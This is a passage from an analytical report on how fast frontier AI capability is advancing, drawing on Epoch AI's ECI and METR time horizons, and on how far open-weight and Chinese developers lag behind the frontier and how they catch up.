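The size of the acceleration depends on where the older period begins. In an earlier analysis that went back to 2021, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had sped up by 90% around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The September figures of 6 and 14 imply a bigger acceleration, roughly 130%, mainly because the old pace looks slower. That edition leaves out everything before 2023 and starts its non-reasoning line at GPT-4, a large advance after which the record hardly moved for almost a year. Starting from that high point makes the line shallower.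 It is safer to say that the pace roughly doubled than to rely on either ratio.

The date is uncertain for a similar reason. An estimated bend in April 2024 is compatible with a sudden change that autumn, so although it comes five months before the first reasoning model, it doesn't show that something else caused the speed-up. A line that can bend but not jump has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time. The two lines in the September data cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, although the change they describe happened that September.

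The September data show no sign of a second acceleration among released models. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### METR's doubling times

On time horizons, acceleration means a shorter doubling time. When METR enlarged its task suite in early 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the trends. METR gives these doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where it reports them:

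| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top figure in the right-hand column uses old estimates for the models from before 2023, which METR didn't retest. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. The early and recent years differ by even more than this, because the record since 2019 includes the fast recent period.

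Both suites show growth speeding up, because the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. With the old suite, growth since 2023 was 19% faster than over the whole record, though the intervals overlapped widely. With the new suite, it was 50% faster. The two trends use overlapping but not identical sets of models, and the estimates for some shared models changed a good deal. Estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% and 11% for the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the new trend steeper.

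METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but that its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and these long tasks determine the horizons of the newest models. The 89-day figure also covers the fewest models and has no published interval, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. Epoch AI found a more modest acceleration in METR's data, of 40% in October 2024.

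In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 110 days, or growing tenfold each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The new tasks make direct comparison with earlier figures risky, but 110 days falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR had already found for the recent past. The update supports continued fast growth but gives no clear evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

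The ECI gives a similar result. If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year should mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. METR's latest figure implies 3.3 doublings a year, which would match an ECI gain of nearly 17 points. Given the uncertainty in both trends, that difference is too small to be a conflict.

### What the Claude Mythos Preview jump could settle

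In spring 2026, METR's result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview persuaded some observers that AI progress was taking off. Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the model's 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR could measure. On 8 May, METR added the model to its chart, along with its warning about figures above 16 hours.

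Such a result provides little information about the pace of progress. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, with an interval from 170 to 729. Suppose the Mythos figure of 960 minutes was exact and the two models were five months apart. The horizon then grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.6, or 0.4 to 2.5 doublings, so the doubling time could have been anything from two months to a year. Both models attempted the same tasks and so share some of the error, which narrows this range somewhat, but the Mythos figure was also very uncertain, which widens it.

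The comparison also depends on which earlier model Mythos is compared with. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 16 is less than half a doubling, which is ordinary progress for a couple of months at the pace METR had found since 2023. So whether Mythos looks like a leap depends partly on the Opus 4.6 estimate, which is very uncertain. The doubt about equal steps applies here too, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses it to argue against calling any single model a big leap.

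Even after a large and certain leap, only later models can show whether the frontier jumped once or started to climb faster. The September edition of the ECI doesn't include Mythos Preview, but it does cover the public models that followed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the reasoning trend in late April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. Nothing beat Fable 5 over the next two months, so by mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend. That is little reason to infer a slowdown, since the record once stood for three and a half months after OpenAI released o1. But the public models in that edition don't show a new, steeper trend either.

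Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes those models and points to a faster pace since late 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The frontier including unreleased models may therefore have sped up again while the public frontier kept its pace, though outsiders can check only the public frontier with any confidence.

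### Is the speed-up temporary?

Reinforcement learning may have given AI a burst of progress that can't continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged METR suite, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

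Reinforcement-learning compute can grow much faster than total training compute only while it is a small share of the total. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year, and reinforcement learning begins with 1% of it and grows twentyfold. Reinforcement learning takes 5% of the total after one year and 25% after two. A third year of twentyfold growth would take it to an impossible 125%, so from then on it can grow little faster than the total. If capability had been rising with each multiplication of reinforcement-learning compute, the extra gains would shrink even though the developer was spending more than ever.

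There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict held-out text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same research effort.

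The same perplexity record weakens the second half. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. If gains from reinforcement learning are running out, gains from pretraining may have returned in time to replace them. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the record is a measurement artefact.

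So far the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared. The ECI's public frontier kept its pace to June 2026, and METR's November figure is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year. But the prediction covers another year, and two years of steady growth since the first reasoning models are compatible with either outcome. A later slowdown would undermine projections of the new rate into the future, but not the finding that progress sped up from 2024 to 2026. How long the pace lasts will depend on computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research.

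### Acceleration beyond verifiable tasks

A verifiable task is one whose answer software can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests or solving a problem with a numerical solution. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks because the developer can score millions of attempts cheaply. It is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to become clear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. Benchmarks also need answers that software can check, so they cover much the same kinds of task as the training. Epoch AI itself warns that the acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest.

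Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November update gives their view some support. When models were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's researchers found none of the results clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

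These results show how well models perform, but acceleration is about how quickly their performance improves. A model can be poor at judging research ideas and still be getting better at it faster than before. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well. The gap between those tasks and easily scored ones can widen while models improve at both, as long as they improve faster on the easily scored ones. To show that open-ended work had missed the speed-up, critics would need scores on the same open-ended tasks from before and after September 2024, and hardly any exist.

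WeirdML is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, but it doesn't fill that gap, because software scores it too, by the accuracy of the model's predictions. A lack of checkable answers therefore can't explain its steady pace. If that pace means anything, it suggests a different, narrower limit, which is that progress sped up more under the conditions developers train for than elsewhere.

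There is also some evidence that fast progress, if not acceleration, extends beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends, although the horizons were very different. Many of these benchmarks had less reliable data than METR's own suite. Some of the tasks, such as steering a car, can also be scored automatically, as programming tasks can, so the comparison is better evidence about progress across subjects than about progress on tasks that require judgement.

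The objection therefore rightly limits the claim to mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results, where Epoch AI and METR have measured acceleration. Nobody has shown whether progress in research judgement, management or persuasion in a negotiation sped up at the same time.

### Whether real work keeps up with the charts

Records from inside AI companies offer an alternative to benchmarks because they cover work that people actually wanted done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the charts are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth. He estimates that AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR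 horizons would suggest task lengths 33 times the OpenAI estimate and 41 times the Google estimate.

Part of that difference is because METR measures how long work takes people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own staff may need only a tenth of the time. A tenfold correction would still leave OpenAI and Google behind the charts by factors of three and four. Real work is messier than a benchmark, which could plausibly explain the rest.

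Naam's case is convincing as a description of what AI can be trusted to do alone. His claim that the gap between the charts and real work is widening matters more to the question of acceleration, because it would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the figures needed for a rough check. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Take the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month. The results are:

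| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The answer depends heavily on the success rate. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. At 80%, it barely grew. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve became flatter, as happens when a model can do some eight-hour jobs but still fails at some short ones. Naam's argument relies on the 80% figure, where growth looks slowest. A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, especially of the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks used to fit the curve. The 50% estimates are much closer to the data.

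The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The overall rate will understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to choose jobs that suit the agents. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem but is less like real work.

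On either threshold, real research work at OpenAI improved more slowly in 2026 than METR's benchmark horizon. That is a reason to discount the benchmark trend when predicting how soon AI will take over a particular job. The comparison doesn't show whether improvement in real work sped up when reasoning models arrived, because OpenAI's monthly record begins in January 2026, more than a year later.

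## Measuring how far behind the frontier a newer developer is

On a chart of capability over time, the frontier and a newer developer each have a line that steps up whenever a new model beats the previous best. The gap is the vertical distance between the two lines on a given day. The lag is the horizontal distance from the developer's present level back to the frontier's line, which is the time since the frontier first reached that level.

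For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in the scores that Epoch AI published that May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, with a score of 159.4, so the gap on 23 April was 7.8 points. The frontier had first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag on 23 April was 5.1 months. The gap changes only when somebody releases a better model, but the lag grows every day until the follower releases one.

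### Converting points into months

If the frontier rises steadily, the two measures are related by

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ frontier's gain in points a year.

Suppose a follower stays 7 points behind. If the frontier gains 8 points a year, roughly its pace on the ECI before the speed-up of 2024, the lag is 10.5 months. If the frontier gains 15, the lag is only 5.6 months. A follower that holds its lag constant instead sees its gap grow:

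| What the follower keeps constant | Frontier gains 8 points a year | Frontier gains 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 7 points | Lag of 10.5 months | Lag of 5.6 months |
| A lag of 6 months | Gap of 4 points | Gap of 7.5 points |

In the first row, the lag nearly halves, so followers now match the leaders' models in about half the time. They are still exactly as far behind in points as before, because they have sped up only as much as the frontier has.

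In the second row, the follower falls further behind in points but stays the same number of months behind. A constant lag in months means only that the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the frontier did, whether the frontier was advancing quickly or slowly.

The formula fails when the frontier moves unevenly. DeepSeek was 3 points behind in both May 2024 and January 2025. In May 2024 the frontier had hardly moved since GPT-4, so DeepSeek was only as good as the leaders had been 14 months earlier, a lag that Epoch AI also reports. In January 2025 its lag was only about one month, because OpenAI's o1 had only just jumped past the level DeepSeek reached that month. Anyone quoting a lag should therefore also quote the gap in points.

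### What Epoch AI has measured

Most published estimates of the lag behind the frontier cover open-weight or Chinese models rather than newer developers in general. These groups overlap heavily, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But xAI, a newer developer, keeps its main models closed, and OpenAI, an older one, has released an open-weight model.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the averages at four months and 8 points. These slight increases are well within the uncertainty of the earlier figures, and Epoch AI had changed its method in between.

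Chinese models looked further behind. In data through about December 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Part of the difference comes from the method, which shortened the open-weight lag in two ways. The October study counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the difference between their scores wasn't statistically significant, whereas a Chinese model had to come within 1 point. The open-weight group also included Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was on a par with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

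In the May 2026 figures, the gap is 8 points and the lag is four months, but at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should be a lag of nearly seven months. The main reason for the difference is that Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the lag but not in the gap. It calculated the gap by subtracting one best estimate from the other. To calculate the lag, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model could count as level even if its best estimate was a few points lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

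This could roughly halve the measured lag for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 2.6 points higher than K2.6. If K2.6 came out ahead of it in 5% of the recalculations, but ahead of the next record-setters less often, the lag would be counted from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models. The lag on 23 April would then be 2.5 months instead of 5.1, although the gap in scores would still be 7.8 points.

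Jumps in the frontier explain much of the remaining difference. On the day it came out, Gemini 3 Pro was 1.9 points above the level K2.6 later reached, so the gap was 1.9 points when the lag was zero. Over the next 5.1 months the frontier gained another 5.9 points, or almost exactly 14 a year. Dividing the full 7.8-point gap by the average pace would give 6.6 months, because this treats the initial jump as if it had taken time.

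### Are the lags getting shorter?

The best-known claim that open models are catching up comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era, they measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model on benchmarks typical of that era.

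In the first era, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 matched o1-preview 8.5 months after its release. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before.

The frontier's own speed-up could account for the first halving. Its pace on the ECI roughly doubled around 2024, which would halve the lag even if the gap in points stayed the same. The speed-up can't account for the second halving, because the public frontier has advanced at a steady pace since the first reasoning models. A real fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 would mean that followers had gained on the leaders.

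The evidence for the second halving is thin, though. It rests on one hand-picked pair of models in the reasoning era and two hand-picked pairs in the agentic era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and the catch-up time measured against GPT-5.2 fell by only 30%. Matching the first model of an era is also weak evidence of how close a developer is to the latest one. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6 points ahead of K2.6 on the ECI.

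Scores within a single edition of the ECI show no sign of halving. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, DeepSeek's updated R1 was 5.1 points behind the frontier when it was released in May 2025, and K2.6 was 6.1 points behind when it was released eleven months later. Between the two releases, the open-weight score rose at a rate of 10.5 points a year and the frontier at 11.7. Given the uncertainty in the scores, these rates are practically the same.

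Other tests disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models came closest around January 2025 and have fallen further behind since. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that the lag on cybersecurity tasks has shrunk. It was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cybersecurity estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the two results don't establish that the lag has widened again.

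Together, these results fit a fairly constant lag better than a shrinking one. They differ from each other by more than any of them has changed since early 2025, so it is hard to detect whether the lag has grown or shrunk by a month or two.

All of these lags also give the age of the leading model that a follower can match today, not the time it will take to match today's leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to calculate a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 had scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, while the newly released Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. That 9-point gap had no effect on the lag, because no follower had yet come near Fable 5's level. AISI similarly warns that its four-to-seven-month figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent leaps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

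### Each company's best and worst moments

A company's lag grows by a month every month between releases and drops when it releases a better model. The table gives the lowest and highest lags for eight companies up to February 2026. The lags come from comparing ECI scores with a straight trend line that rises 15 points a year from April 2024, so a model above the line has a negative lag.

| Company | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
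|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 months (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 months (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months (July 2025) | 10.0 months (April 2025) |
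| Mistral | 4.6 months (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Even the leaders have been more than five months behind the trend, usually just before a big release, so a lag of that size does not prove that a company has dropped out of the leading group. The newer developers differ more in how far they fall behind between releases than in how close they come to the trend at their best.

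DeepSeek's two extremes are only a month apart. Meta's recovery was even more abrupt. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scores at 155.1. The frontier had first reached that level on 5 February, so Meta went from more than a year and a half behind to about two months behind in a single day, while the frontier didn't move.

Journalists usually write about a trailing developer when it releases a new model, which is when its lag is shortest. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A fairer comparison averages the lag over every day of a release cycle, as Epoch AI does in its 2026 figures, or compares one release day with another. However, averages are slow to reflect a change that really is sudden.

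### Tuning to popular benchmarks

A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark without making its model much better at anything else. It can let test questions slip into the training data or, as Cloutier and colleagues describe, build reinforcement-learning tasks that closely imitate the benchmark. Leaders can do the same, so these methods shorten a follower's measured lag only if the follower uses them more. At 14 points a year, a 3-point advantage from using them more would shorten the measured lag by about two and a half months.

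Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, lags behind the frontier range from two to eight months. The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that at maximum effort the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek inferred from this that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

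The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and got a longer lag. CAISI (2026) judged that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were some two months old. On CAISI's own suite it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to the suite before seeing any results, and two of the nine benchmarks in it used tasks that weren't public. Some of the scores show where V4 fell short:

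| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public, mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public, science | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public, software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Non-public, software | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Non-public, abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the public tests and 16 or 17 percentage points behind on the non-public ones. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. Each 200 points on that scale triples the odds of solving a given task, so Opus had about three times V4's odds, although the two looked equal on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

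The two groups of tests differ in more than secrecy. PortBench involves rewriting whole command-line programs in another language, which is a longer job than answering a science question, and V4 may be worse at long jobs. V4 also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from existing public challenges. A fault in how CAISI ran the model is less likely, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

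The 17-benchmark analysis supports the same suspicion with a wider range of models. For each benchmark, it used score thresholds, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Tuning doesn't explain all of that difference either. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models so that the questions stay secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in the private benchmark FrontierMath, which may have helped its models reach thresholds early. Both effects would lengthen the measured lag on private tests. The true general lag is probably between the public and private figures, and closer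 to the private one if the follower has clearly tuned its models for the public tests.

Tuning affects the trend only if its extent changes. If followers always gain 3 points more from it than leaders do, every measured lag is too short by a similar amount, and the direction of change is still right. If followers start to tune harder, the measured lag shrinks just as it would if they were catching up. The best available check is to compare public and private tests over time. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the public and private trends have much the same shape, which suggests that the difference is fairly stable.

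Missing results can have the opposite effect, because a developer appears to make no progress until its new models are tested. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that it had too few evaluations of the newest open-weight models to score them, so the gap then probably looked larger than it was.

### Models that the leaders hold back or delay

Release dates measure when the public can use a model, not when its developer can. With both delays counted from the end of training,

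public lag = lag between finished models − leader's delay + follower's delay.

Suppose a leading developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May. A newer developer finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. The newer developer is six months behind in what it can build, but the release dates are only three months apart.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays were already long for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after it finished training. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean that 114 days passed before the release of Claude Fable 5. If those two cases are typical, leaders have shortened their delays. Shorter delays would lengthen the public lag, so longer safety testing couldn't explain why open models seem to catch up faster. However, this comparison uses only two cases, and one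 depends on an assumed date.

A leading developer can also withhold its best model entirely, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the true gap for this reason. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in the spring of 2026, a newer developer could get closer to the public frontier without getting any closer to Anthropic's best system.

Both kinds of delay became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause holds back only the public frontier, because Anthropic still has the models, but the training delay also holds back what Anthropic itself can do.

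Either can shorten the public lag even if every follower's pace stays the same. Suppose Anthropic would have released a record-setting model on 1 May 2027 but instead releases it six weeks later, in mid-June. If a follower matches that model on 1 November in either case, its lag falls from six months to about four and a half. The gap in points changes sooner. A follower improving at 14 points a year gains 1.6 points on the existing record during the six-week delay, but its lag doesn't fall until it reaches the delayed model's level months later. The gap widens again as soon as Anthropic releases the model.

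The effect could also be much smaller than this, because OpenAI or Google could release a record-setting model in the meantime. If one of them reaches the same level on 1 May, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the public frontier or the follower's lag.

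## Finding out how a newer developer caught up

A newer developer can catch up by buying more compute, copying ideas that others have shown to work, training on the outputs of a stronger model, or inventing better methods. Most do all four, but the mix determines whether a developer's rise is evidence about progress at the frontier or only about how followers catch up.

We can compare the four routes by how much each adds to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up by acquiring ten times as many chips, by becoming ten times as efficient as the leader, or by doubling its compute and becoming five times as efficient. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if the leader doesn't also use it. If both adopt a method that halves the compute needed for training, the leader still has ten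 times as much effective compute. Epoch AI's argument in *Keeping up with the GPTs* starts from this point.

### Buying compute

xAI shows how quickly money can buy a place near the frontier. Elon Musk launched the company in 2023, and it built Colossus, a supercomputer in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, in 122 days. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* ranks it second among AI developers in the compute it owns, behind only Google, though OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about two years after its launch, it was roughly a month behind the ECI trend.

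Staying there has been expensive. O'Brien (2026) reported that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, ahead of a planned share offering. Drawing on the offering documents, Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts capital spending on AI at $12.7 billion in 2025. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts it at $7.72 billion for the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of about $31 billion. It also reports that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025.

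Even so, xAI fell behind and had to catch up a second time. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained on tens of thousands of newer Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. A month later Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Grok 4.3 and 2 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). Musk predicted that the next version would beat every existing model, according to Axios. In November he conceded that the still unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

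xAI has therefore come close to the frontier twice, with more chips of its own than almost any rival, but by September 2026 it had never set a record on the ECI. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and an article in R&D World calls xAI the least capital-efficient of the major developers.

Meta's history is better evidence that compute isn't enough, because Meta could afford plenty of it all along. After Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025. Its first model, Muse Spark, took nine months to build and came out in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). That release cut Meta's lag from more than a year and a half to about two months.

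The restart gave Meta new people and a new training recipe as well as chips. To test the recipe, Meta's researchers trained a series of small models, worked out how performance rises with compute, and compared the compute needed to reach a given level. The new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Much of that saving, made in about a year, may have come from methods the leaders already used, so it measures Meta's recovery rather than the whole field's pace. Meta also describes the recipe as more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their best systems, so the comparison probably leaves out the most important ones.

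In October 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) described the previous fourteen months as a move from rebuilding its foundations to "pushing the frontier". Meta had trained the new models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Muse Wonder Full came within 2 points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and was 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it. On the new version Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Astra 57, while no Meta model scored above 50, which put Muse Wonder Full at least 7 points behind Astra.

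In principle, a developer can pass the leaders by buying compute, because chips work equally well whether or not another developer has gone first. But when the buyer stops short of the frontier, this route has the least bearing on whether AI progress is accelerating. A third company running training jobs on a hundred thousand chips adds a third strong model without improving on the best one. If chip makers can't raise their output, the new buyer may even leave fewer chips for the leading companies.

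### Replicating known ideas

Published research is the easiest thing to copy. DeepSeek described a memory-saving design called multi-head latent attention in its papers, and *Kimi K2* (2025) acknowledges that Moonshot adopted a similar one for its own model. Ideas also come from universities. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, traces one of the main design changes in Kimi K3 to Gated Delta Networks, a method that researchers introduced in late 2024. The method reached models near the frontier about a year and a half later.

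Staff who change employer bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising experiments failed. But staff also move from newer developers to the leaders, which usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. A rich latecomer can outbid the leaders, as Meta did, and leaders can lose people quickly. Axios reported in August 2026 that Google had lost many senior researchers, including its chief scientist.

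Sometimes a developer only needs to know that something can be done. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but it didn't publish the details. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, so RoseTTAFold fell twice as far short of a perfect score. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

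Reasoning models spread the same way. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 with their own within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Copying should save money mainly on experiments, since a follower that already knows what works can go straight to the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research compute went to final training runs. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had just disclosed their compute spending in order to sell shares in Hong Kong. The last column follows from the other two:

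| Company | Yearly spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Total spent for each dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

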